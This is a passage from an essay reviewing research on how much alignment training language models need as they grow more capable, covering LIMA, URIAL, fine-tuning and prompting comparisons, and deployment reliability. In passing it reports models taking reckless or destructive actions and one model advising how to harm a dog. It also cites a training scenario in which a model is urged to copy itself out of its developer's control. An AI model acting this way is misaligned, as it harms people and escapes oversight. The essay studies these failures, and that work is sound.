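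In the earlier example, a model is meant to help its users, and the closest look-alike goal is to please them. If the two goals call for different replies in 1 conversation out of 1,000, a random sample will contain, on average, one example per 1,000 that distinguishes them, whatever the model's size.

Greater sample efficiency can make the problem worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model needs 10,000 examples to do well on ordinary tests and a large one needs only 300. The small model's data will include about ten cases where helping the user and pleasing the user call for different replies, while the large model's will include 0.3 on average and has a 74% chance of including none. If the developer stops at 300 because the model already behaves well, the data may contain nothing that favours helping over pleasing. Testing on random conversations won't expose the gap, since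 a model that has learned to please gives the intended reply 99.9% of the time.

Labelling errors make it harder to learn from the examples that distinguish the intended rule from a rival rule. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a set of 1,000 examples has about 50 wrong labels. If only one example distinguishes the two rules, the intended rule conflicts with about 50 labels and the rival with about 51.

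When the alignment data contain no case where helping and pleasing call for different responses, training on them doesn't change the odds between those two rules. If pretraining made helping nine times as likely as pleasing, the model ends up with the right rule 90% of the time. If better pretraining does raise those odds, this is the best reply for the view that more capable models need less alignment training.

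In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about how the model should behave, then gave them alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed, so the fine-tuning examples must have been compatible with more than one set of values. This comparison doesn't test the effect of model size.

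Such documents may have little influence in situations unlike those they describe. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, for the model it studied, this kind of training changed behaviour in situations similar to those in the documents and had less effect in others. On realistic chat and agent tests, the model scored about the same whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AI or badly behaved AI.

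Developers can write training conversations instead of sampling them at random. Ten conversations written so that helping the user and pleasing the user require different responses contain as many deciding cases as 10,000 random ones. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends something similar for high-stakes decisions. In one scenario it suggests, a user argues convincingly that the model must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster.

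The essay uses forks to explain why the choice of cases matters. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably cope with four. It may fail on two or six, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is even further from its training. Expecting a chatbot's good manners to extend to running the world is a leap of roughly that last kind. But someone can write the deciding cases only after thinking of the rival rule. The essay also warns that training a model to hold a goal that conflicts with the rest of its training might backfire once the model is capable enough to detect the conflict.

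A strong model might also be good at finding cases where two rules conflict. Training could then need far fewer examples, and much of the work could shift to choosing them.

### A standard that rises with use

Someone who holds the growing-demand view can accept that larger models are easier to teach, and even that they generalise well, because the view is about the standard those models have to meet.

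Anthropic's April 2026 risk report says that people use Mythos Preview, its most capable and best-aligned model at the time, with more autonomy than any earlier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's admission that the model also carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released up to then. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does because the guide's skill takes them on harder climbs.

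The reliability required of a model can grow quickly as it takes more actions. Suppose an older model takes 1 million actions a day and fails at 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 a day. If its successor takes 1 billion actions a day, keeping the total at 100 failures requires a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, which is 1,000 times lower.

Suppose the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of alignment data D, as 0.01/√D. The older model reached a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 10,000 examples. Cutting that rate by a factor of 1,000 takes a million (1,000²) times as much data, or 10 billion examples. If the successor learns ten times as much from each example, it still needs 1 billion, which is 100,000 times what the older model used. It would have to learn a million times as much from each example to need no more data than the older model did.

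Checking also gets harder. To be 95% confident that a model fails no more than once in 10 million actions, a tester would need to see about 30 million representative actions without a failure.

The result depends heavily on the square root, an assumption borrowed from statistics, where the error of an average shrinks at that rate. If greater capability also changed how fast the model improves, and the successor's failure rate were 0.01/D, it would reach 1 in 10 million with 100,000 examples, only ten times as many as the older model needed. Measuring sample efficiency at one modest standard can't distinguish these cases, because they diverge only at low failure rates.

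Holding the total number of failures fixed as use grows is also a debatable standard. It makes sense if a single failure could be catastrophic. For minor errors, people may care more about the failure rate per task, which doesn't have to fall just because they use the model more.

Millidge suggests treating anything doubtful as bad. This could prevent many failures without training the model on each one, though a model that stops too often is less useful. Developers can also limit what a model can access, which reduces harm without additional training.

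Results from recent models partly support the optimists. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and also refused fewer harmless requests, so it didn't become safer just by doing less. However, in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did slightly worse on its alignment tests than the older Mythos Preview and still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively. These comparisons show how well finished models behave, but not how much alignment signal it took to get that behavior.

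### Where the views part

These views differ on five questions, and someone can side with one view on some questions and another view on others. Soares, for instance, could accept that small signals are enough on today's tests and that larger models need fewer of them, yet remain just as worried because he doubts that the results will carry over.

| Question | What the falling-need view expects | What its opponents expect |
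|---|---|---|
| Do small signals suffice? | A prompt or a thousand examples can produce honesty and sensible refusals as well as good format | Format comes cheaply, and reliable conduct takes much more |
| Does post-training add abilities? | It mostly draws out what the base model can already do | It builds new skills, which need their own training in conduct |
| Do weak labels suffice? | A strong model sees past its supervisor's mistakes | A strong model may learn those mistakes more accurately |
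| Does size itself lower the need? | Larger models reach the same standard with fewer examples | Savings appear on ordinary tests, and rising standards can cancel them |
| Do savings carry over to new situations? | Conduct learned in a few settings extends to many others | It holds near the training examples and weakens further away |

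## Making an assistant from a thousand examples or a prompt

In May 2023, researchers at Meta AI and three universities reported that fine-tuning a base model on 1,000 examples had made it a competent chatbot. At the time, developers fine-tuned on datasets of up to millions of examples and then collected human feedback. Later that year, another group got similar results by putting three examples in a prompt, without any fine-tuning. These are the best-known experiments supporting the idea that a small number of examples is enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

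### A thousand chosen examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model might continue a user's question as if it were part of a forum thread or an exam paper, or it might give a helpful answer. If the hypothesis is right, the base model can already write the helpful answer, and alignment training only makes it give that answer instead of the other continuations.

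LIMA infers from this hypothesis that a fairly small set of examples should "sufficiently" tune a base model, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". People have since interpreted the hypothesis differently. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that some supporters cite how few examples a model needs, others how few of its parameters have to change, and others what a prompt can do without changing the model.

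To study how many examples alignment needs, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses totaling about 750,000 tokens. They called the result LIMA, for "less is more for alignment".

| Source of the training examples | Number |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 |
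| Reddit story prompts | 150 |
| Written by the authors | 200 |
| An existing set of language tasks, lightly edited | 50 |

They used a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer to its question and had a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They wrote their own answers in one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. For thirteen toxic or malicious prompts, they wrote full or partial refusals with an explanation.

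More human judgement went into the examples than their number suggests. A Stack Exchange score is upvotes minus downvotes, so those 400 answers received at least 4,000 upvotes in total. The researchers also picked the final version of the model by hand, using 50 further prompts, because the usual automatic measure, prediction error, got worse as the answers got better. They say that writing such examples takes a lot of effort and would be hard to scale up.

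The main test used 300 new prompts, most of which the researchers had written themselves. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and chose the better one, or said neither was better. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of LLaMA 65B that the researchers had fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples.

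Only the Alpaca comparison keeps the base model the same, so differences in pretraining might explain why LIMA beat DaVinci003 and lost to GPT-4. Even in the Alpaca comparison, the datasets differ in quality as well as size. The result shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 poorer ones, but 52,000 good ones might have done even better.

### When more examples helped

Zhou and colleagues tested quantity separately by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers of increasing size. Its responses didn't improve, even when the sample was 16 times as large as the smallest one. The quality and variety of the data did matter. Filtering the answers raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale, and varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions.

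The plateau depends on how the responses were scored. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each one for helpfulness, and under its instructions a 6, the top mark, differed from a 5 largely in layout, such as the use of headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model that made fewer factual mistakes or refused more reliably might gain little on this scale. The additional data also came from the same website, so the experiment doesn't show what more varied data would have added.

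Adding a few examples helped a lot when they covered something the first thousand had left out. The original examples were all single exchanges, and in six of ten test conversations LIMA stopped following the user's prompts within three turns. Training again from the base model with 30 longer dialogues added raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In an earlier trial, six examples with strict formatting requirements had taught the model to produce structured documents, including a marketing plan, though none of the examples was a marketing plan.

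Thirty dialogues can't teach a model how conversation works, so there is good reason to think it learned this in pretraining. But a thousand examples of good single answers hadn't been enough to make it converse well, and someone had to notice that before adding the dialogues. If most behaviours can be taught with so few examples, the amount of training signal a developer needs may depend mainly on how many behaviours need their own examples.

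### What the human comparisons left out

Critics of the paper complained that "equal or better" makes LIMA look stronger than it was. Against Claude, annotators preferred LIMA's answer 24% of the time and Claude's 54%, and had no clear preference in 22% of cases. Splitting the ties evenly gives Claude 65% of the comparisons. That is still a good result for 1,000 examples, but it leaves LIMA behind the best models of the time.

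They also complained that LIMA reported no standard benchmarks. Leaving out tests of general knowledge seems less serious to me, since many of them measure abilities that alignment training barely affects, and asking people to compare answers is a reasonable way to test a chatbot. The omission matters more for tasks with a right answer. When Raghavendra and colleagues trained a newer model on LIMA's examples, its maths improved far less than when they used the same number of maths examples.

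The objection about safety is the hardest to answer. Developers use human feedback partly to make harmful replies rare, and comparing answers by which one people prefer will mostly miss rare failures. Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implied. For example, one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and make it look natural, and LIMA suggested an antihistamine.

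The paper didn't test the other models on these prompts, so it is hard to know how good 80% was. It does say that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer. Whether a small dataset is sufficient depends on how many unsafe answers are acceptable, although one could argue that the hypothesis is about what alignment training teaches, not how reliable the model is.

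The paper contains little about model size. According to a footnote, 1,000 examples could also tune the 7B model, but training was more stable with at least 2,000. This fits the idea that larger models need fewer examples. However, the paper gives no scores for this, and it includes no experiment that trains the 7B and 65B models on a series of matched datasets. The main result shows that 1,000 examples were enough for one large model to chat well.

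### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence of what alignment training changes. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable next token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

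Llama-2 7B was compared with its chat version in this way on 1,000 prompts. The chat model's token was ranked first by the base model at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. At the remaining 7.8%, called "shifted" positions, most of the tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about the dog's size came at positions where the models agreed. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results.

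The base and tuned models' predictions differed most in the first few tokens of an answer. Once an answer had begun in the style of an assistant, the base model usually continued it much as the tuned model would.

This is good evidence that the facts in the answers came from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that alignment training does little, because at every position the base model continues the tuned model's text rather than its own. When it has only its own text to continue, it may repeat the question or make up new ones, as the authors note.

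Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important. In an answer of 300 tokens, 8% is 24 tokens, and one of those may be the word that begins a refusal. Lin and colleagues list "sorry" and "cannot" among the tokens that often shift. So the few tokens that alignment training changes can determine whether a model helps with a dangerous request.

The finding may not extend to reasoning either. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews this line of work and accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models is stylistic, but its own results suggest that the ability to reason is less superficial.

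### Three examples in a prompt

If alignment training mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt and called the method URIAL. The prompt begins with instructions describing a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with example answers. The questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective might get a suspect to confess without violating their rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money.

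The answers engage with the question, list numbered points where that makes sense, and end with a short summary. The reply about the friend comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better ones. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every user.

This style is modelled on the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which the paper tentatively attributes to large amounts of human feedback. That feedback was needed to find out what people like, even though the result fits on two pages. The prompt's token count therefore leaves out the work of finding out what to put in it.

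The test of URIAL used 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 malicious ones for safety. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The bare prompt contains only a simple template, and the tuned models are the official chat versions.

| Base model | Bare prompt | URIAL, 1 example | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Tuned version |
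|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | – | 4.33 | 4.37 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.62 | 4.74 | – | 4.67 |

With three examples, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B beat their tuned versions, while the weaker Llama-2 7B fell slightly short. The authors concluded that fine-tuning and human feedback may matter less than people thought when the base model is well pretrained, at least on the kinds of task they tested. They still expect tuning to be necessary for coding, maths and agents.

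Some of this success came from flaws in the tuned models. The tuned Llama-2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and the tuned Mistral 7B denied that Facebook had changed its name, a question the prompted base model answered correctly. Beating these models shows that a prompt can work better than some poorly done tuning.

Unlike LIMA, this experiment compares two sizes of model on the same signal. Llama-2 70B scored 4.62 with one example, while the 7B model scored only 4.37 with eight, so the larger model needed fewer examples to reach a given score on this test. But three examples raised the two models' scores by almost the same amount, 1.43 points for the 7B and 1.41 for the 70B. The larger model kept the lead it already had, so its greater general competence may explain why it needed fewer examples.

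The safety scores are more interesting because the larger model started with no lead. With the bare prompt, the 7B model scored 1.57 and the 70B model 1.50. With three examples, the 7B model scored 4.29 and the 70B model 4.96. With eight examples, including a second one about safety, the 7B model caught up, scoring 4.97. The 70B model scored 4.88 with the instructions and the single example about renewable energy, which is unrelated to refusing requests.

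This is the clearest sign in these studies that a larger model needs less signal to behave well, as opposed to writing well. But the test covered only two models from one family and used openly malicious requests, with ChatGPT as the grader. Requests with a hidden purpose, like the one about the neighbour's dog, might have given a different result.

### The same prompt on stronger models

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI doesn't normally make available. It used MT-Bench, an established test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10.

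| Base model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
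| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Only two prompted models, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, beat their tuned versions on the first reply, and Lin and colleagues had already tested both. Every prompted model did worse than its tuned version on the second reply.

Zhao and colleagues say the prompt falls short "especially with more capable base LLMs". That is roughly right when scores are averaged over both replies. GPT-4-Base has the largest shortfall, at 2.49 points, followed by Llama-3 70B at 2.34, while the shortfall for Llama-2 7B is 1.70.

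The pattern is different in the first replies, where the shortfall is 1.39 points for Llama-2 7B and 1.00 for GPT-4-Base. From the small to the large model, it falls from 1.45 to 1.25 in the Llama-3 family and disappears in the Llama-2 family. The large average shortfalls come from the second replies, where GPT-4-Base scores four points below its tuned version.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that second replies are weaker because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. They tested this on two smaller models by extending each example to a second turn. With Llama-3.1 8B, the score for second replies rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and three more two-turn examples brought it to 6.71, still a point below the tuned version. Mistral 7B v0.2 improved less. They didn't repeat the test with GPT-4-Base, so it's unclear how much of its shortfall comes from the lack of follow-up questions in the examples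 rather than a real limit on prompting.

The shortfall is a poor measure of whether models need less signal, because the tuned models were improving too. From Llama-2 7B to Llama-3 8B, the score of the prompted model's first reply rose by 1.09 points with the same prompt, and the tuned version's score rose by 1.15. The gap therefore stayed about the same, even though the same small signal produced a much better assistant.

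### How much the examples contribute

Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from the settings used to generate text, not from the prompt. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable next token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. When the settings allowed more randomness, the base model's answers got much worse, while the tuned model's stayed about as good. Tuning had made good answers likely enough that the model still produced them when its tokens were chosen more randomly, which matters to anyone who needs a model to behave well every time.

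The content of the examples mattered as well as their style. The researchers took a prompt with six examples and shifted the answers by one, so that each question was paired with the answer to another question. Llama-3.1 8B scored 2.13 with this prompt, compared with 7.81 with the right answers and 6.25 with no examples. The mismatch should have done little harm if the model had been picking up only the tone and layout of an assistant. The model also seems to have learned from the examples whether an answer should address the question.

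Adding examples to the prompt raised scores for first replies, but the gains stopped somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding many. One extra example, picked from 100 candidates, raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more raised it to 7.81. The tuned version scored 8.27.

The researchers then compared prompting to fine-tuning on the same examples, using as few as 3 and as many as 4,000 from a high-quality dataset. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods did about equally well on first replies up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama-3.1 8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt, which had 20 or 30.

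On second replies, fine-tuning did clearly better than prompting with both models. Fine-tuning improved as the dataset grew, even though the data contained only single exchanges. Prompting got worse as the researchers added examples, and eventually did worse than using no examples. So a prompt can convey a behaviour it demonstrates very efficiently, but in this experiment prompting carried over less well than fine-tuning to a situation the examples didn't demonstrate. Zhao and colleagues tested only how well models follow instructions, so these results don't cover safety.

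### Imitating a tuned model

Answers with similar scores can differ greatly, so Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the text itself to find out whether tuned models produce anything that base models can't. They reduced each answer to its set of word stems, then measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of stems in both by the number in either.

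Researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B to see what tuning removes. An answer from the chat version tended to combine useful points that the base model would spread over several attempts, and the points it left out were mostly unhelpful. On disputed questions, the chat version usually presented both sides, while the base model usually argued for yes or no.

Next they tried to reproduce the tuned model's answers by prompting the base model. They sampled five answers to each question and looked for the one closest to the tuned model's. With their best prompt, the similarity was 0.33 on a set of open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 between two answers from the tuned model itself. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

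Their best prompt contained a summary of the tuned model's answer to the same question the base model had to answer. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can write such an answer once told roughly what to say, but not that it would have chosen that content itself. A new summary for every question also provides much more alignment signal than three fixed examples. On the disputed questions, the base model scored 4.00 for helpfulness with plain URIAL, and the chat version scored 4.78. The authors tested no model above 7B and warn that the largest models may behave differently.

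A better fixed prompt is another way to close the gap. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each candidate example changed a base model's scores, kept the best ones and had GPT-4o rewrite them in the most effective style. The best all-round prompt had two informative examples and one refusal. On Lin and colleagues' test, it scored 4.60 with Mistral 7B, against 4.50 for URIAL. The two prompts were almost level with Llama-2 7B, and the RIDE prompt was slightly worse with OLMo 7B. The searching and rewriting gained very little, so URIAL was probably already close to the best that three examples can do for these models.

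When Hua and colleagues replaced the example refusal with a third informative example, Llama-2 7B's safety score fell from 4.45 to 2.81 and Mistral 7B's from 4.89 to 4.13. At this size, examples of good ordinary answers did not make up for the missing refusal. This makes the 70B model's score of 4.88 with only the renewable energy example look more impressive, though the two studies used different prompts and judges.

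Hua and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B with their prompt beat the first official tuned version, v0.1, on all three of their tests. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the next tuned version scored 8.06 on first replies and its base model with a prompt scored 6.99, so better post-training soon put the tuned model ahead.

### Does a larger model need a smaller signal?

Most of these scores come from a language model that graded one or two chat replies for helpfulness, clarity and tone. The studies that tested safety mainly used obviously harmful requests. None of the studies tested whether a model stays honest when honesty is inconvenient, or whether it avoids reckless actions in a long task. They support the claim that a small signal can produce a pleasant and useful chatbot, but most of them didn't test how model size affects this result.

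Zhao and colleagues' scores allow a rough check against a fixed standard, such as the tuned Llama-2 7B's first-reply score of 7.14. With the same three examples, the four largest base models (Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 70B, Mixtral and GPT-4-Base) all reach that score, but only one of the five small ones does. This is a modest standard, and it covers only a single reply.

The advantage mostly disappears when replies to the follow-up question are scored too. The tuned Llama-2 7B averages 6.53 over both replies. With the URIAL prompt, GPT-4-Base averages 6.50 and Llama-3 70B averages 6.40, so two of the strongest base models in the study score slightly below a tuned model a fraction of their size. The prompted models also lose their advantage when compared with a stronger tuned model. The tuned Llama-3 8B scores 8.29 on first replies, and none of the nine prompted models reaches that, though Mixtral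 comes within 0.01.

Differences in pretraining can matter as much as size. In Hua and colleagues' tests of three models of about the same size, OLMo 7B scored 3.51 with URIAL, Llama-2 7B scored 4.15 and Mistral 7B scored 4.50. Their safety scores differed even more, at 2.70, 4.42 and 4.89. The same thousand tokens may have helped some base models much more than others, or those models may have been better to begin with. Hua and colleagues report a score without examples only for Llama-2, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

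Zhao and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may partly compensate for poor examples. When they fine-tuned on a lower-quality dataset, both models did worse, but Llama-3.1 8B lost much less than Mistral 7B v0.2. Two models are too few to establish the effect.

All these scores come from base models of 2023 and 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares sample outputs from Qwen3 and Llama-3 base models. The Qwen3 models wrote well-organised answers and kept to a consistent persona, while the Llama-3 models often repeated generic definitions or echoed the prompt. The paper describes Qwen3 as more "alignment-ready" and suggests that Llama-3 may need stronger guidance. This is what the falling-need view predicts. However, the comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much less guidance Qwen3 needs,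 and Qwen3 may simply have seen more chatbot text in pretraining.

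## Whether post-training adds abilities or surfaces existing ones

A thousand examples, or three in a prompt, can turn a base model into a pleasant assistant. So few examples can't contain much knowledge, so most of what the assistant knows must come from pretraining. It is harder to say whether abilities such as reasoning also come mostly from pretraining. Post-training should mostly surface abilities the base model already has if the falling-need view is right, and build new ones if the new-behaviour view is right. Most experiments on this question use maths, because a program can check the answers.

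### What more examples add

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis by fine-tuning base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples of a single task. The tasks were grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), coding, following instructions with several constraints, and answering questions that take two steps. For instance, to say which government post a film's star later held, a model must first work out who the star was. They trained the smaller models on 100 examples, then 500, 1,000, 5,000 and so on until the data ran out, at 2,700 examples for the two-step questions and 7,500 for maths.

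The scores rose along a power law, P = aD^(1/b), where P is the percentage score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on maths, a is about 18.2 and b about 7.3, so ten times as many examples multiply the score by 10^(1/7.3), or about 1.37. The formula gives 34% with 100 examples, 47% with 1,000 and 62% with all 7,500. Each extra point takes more examples than the one before. But the scores kept rising after the first few hundred examples, whereas they should have levelled off if a handful brought out everything the base model could do. They rose in a similar way on a newer set of maths problems, so the model probably hadn't just memorised the test.

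Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, so they can't explain the later gains. The authors add that reasoning errors tracked the total number of mistakes almost perfectly, with an r² of 0.98 on maths. But format errors tracked it nearly as well, at 0.93, and both figures come from one model at four stages of training, so I wouldn't read much into the difference. The levelling-off is better evidence. After those first 100 examples, the model may have learned to reason better or to make better use of reasoning it already had, and the authors allow for both.

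The content of the examples mattered. Llama-3 8B solved 46.5% of the maths problems after training on 1,000 maths examples, but only 14.7% after training on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model 0.24% of the time. It seems to have rewarded answers that read like a chatbot's, even when they were wrong. The judge did favour the more accurate model on the two-step questions, by 57% to 20%, so such judges don't always mislead. Still, much of the evidence that a small training signal makes a good assistant comes from them.

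Raghavendra and colleagues also compared model sizes and report that the larger models' curves bend upwards as the data grows. The constants of their curves support this only in part. On maths, ten times as many examples multiply the score of Llama-3 70B by 1.29, less than the 1.37 for the 8B model. The 70B model gains more in percentage points, rising from about 53% to 69% between 100 and 1,000 examples. To reach 60%, the 8B model needs about 6,000 examples and the 70B model about 290. On the two-step questions, the 70B model's estimated score from the curves is 41% after 100 examples, while the 8B model's is 34% after all 2,700. The 70B curves are based on few training runs, but the comparison is between models from one family trained on the same data. The larger model needed far fewer examples for a given score, though it too was still improving.

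### Teaching a model recent news

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge has to come from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ends, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, so the direct question was which artist had that song, and the two-step question was who that artist's father is.

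They compared the base model with a version they had fine-tuned on older two-step questions, which contained no recent news. They tested each model with no help, after fine-tuning it on the events, and with the relevant event in its prompt.

| Llama-3 8B | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no help | 8% | 12% |
| Post-trained, no help | 32% | 27% |
| Base, fine-tuned on the events | 65% | 37% |
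| Post-trained, fine-tuned on the events | 81% | 55% |
| Base, event in the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Post-trained, event in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

Fine-tuning can clearly add facts. The authors also conclude that a model with reasoning training absorbs new facts better, but the table supports this only in part. Fine-tuning on the events raised the two-step score by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the post-trained one, so most of the post-trained model's lead existed before fine-tuning. With the event in the prompt, the post-trained model did gain much more, 44 points compared with 22 for the base model.

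The base model answered only 49% of the direct questions when the prompt contained the answer. A model that can write fluent English can presumably copy a name from its prompt, so part of the problem must have been getting it to answer at all. General chat training helped with that. After fine-tuning on LIMA's examples, the base model scored 48% on the two-step questions with the event in the prompt, which closed more than a third of the gap. The experiment used a single model size.

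### How far a change to the output layer goes

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as the part of alignment that a change to the model's output layer alone can supply. A language model passes text through many layers, which combine information from different tokens and produce a list of numbers summarising the text so far. The output layer then turns that list into a score for every possible next token. Changing the output layer can make a model begin with "To find the total" instead of a heading, but it can't alter how the model relates the quantities in a problem to one another.

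Researchers froze all of a Llama-2 base model except its output layer, which they trained to match the next-token probabilities of the official chat version as closely as possible. Training on the chat version's probabilities avoided adding knowledge that alignment hadn't supplied.

| Llama-2 model | Maths problems solved | Answers both true and informative | Maximally harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
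| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The new output layer eliminated toxic text and maximally harmful answers to dangerous requests. In maths, it recovered 53% of the chat version's gain for the 7B model and 62% for the 13B. The truthfulness result is less clear than the paper's summary suggests, because the 7B model recovered 94% of the gain but the 13B only 67%, on a test of 100 questions. Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model each recovered about 74%.

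In one maths problem, the chat model and the altered base model both worked out that a customer's pastries cost $204, $160 and $330. The chat model correctly added these up to $694, but the altered model got $894. The output layer had given the altered model the step-by-step presentation but not the reliable arithmetic.

Fine-tuning on LIMA's thousand examples, by contrast, did not make these models safer. The share of maximally harmful answers rose from 66% to 84% in the 7B model and from 80% to 82% in the 13B model. The three-example URIAL prompt cut it to 7% and 5%, respectively. LIMA's data contains few refusals, while one of URIAL's three examples is a refusal, so we can learn little from the number of examples here without also considering what they demonstrate.

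Chen and colleagues then trained a similar correction on the 7B models' token scores and applied it to the 13B base model. Without any alignment data of its own, the larger model stopped giving maximally harmful answers, and its truthfulness score rose from 23% to 55%. This modestly supports the view that more capable models need less alignment training, but the models are close in size and the harmful requests were undisguised.

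A change that is superficial in this sense can also still take a lot of training to teach. The output layer learned from the chat model's probabilities at every token of its answers to about 3,000 questions, so it relied on the training Meta had already done to produce the chat model.

### Adaptation measured in bits

Task complexity, the measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues introduced, counts information regardless of where in the network it goes. A task consists of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

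C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T.

They restate the superficial alignment hypothesis in these terms, as the claim that for many tasks that would otherwise take a very long program, a short program is enough if it can call the pretrained model. They plot program length against score rather than setting a cutoff for either.

No general method can calculate this quantity exactly, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and some of those may run forever. But any working program sets an upper limit. If a 5,000-bit program reaches the score, the complexity is at most 5,000 bits and could be much less. Finding a short program therefore proves that little information is enough, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the task needs more.

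The researchers built their programs in three ways:

- A program can contain compressed training examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- A program can contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a frozen model. These usually take 16 bits each.
- A program can contain a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before each question.

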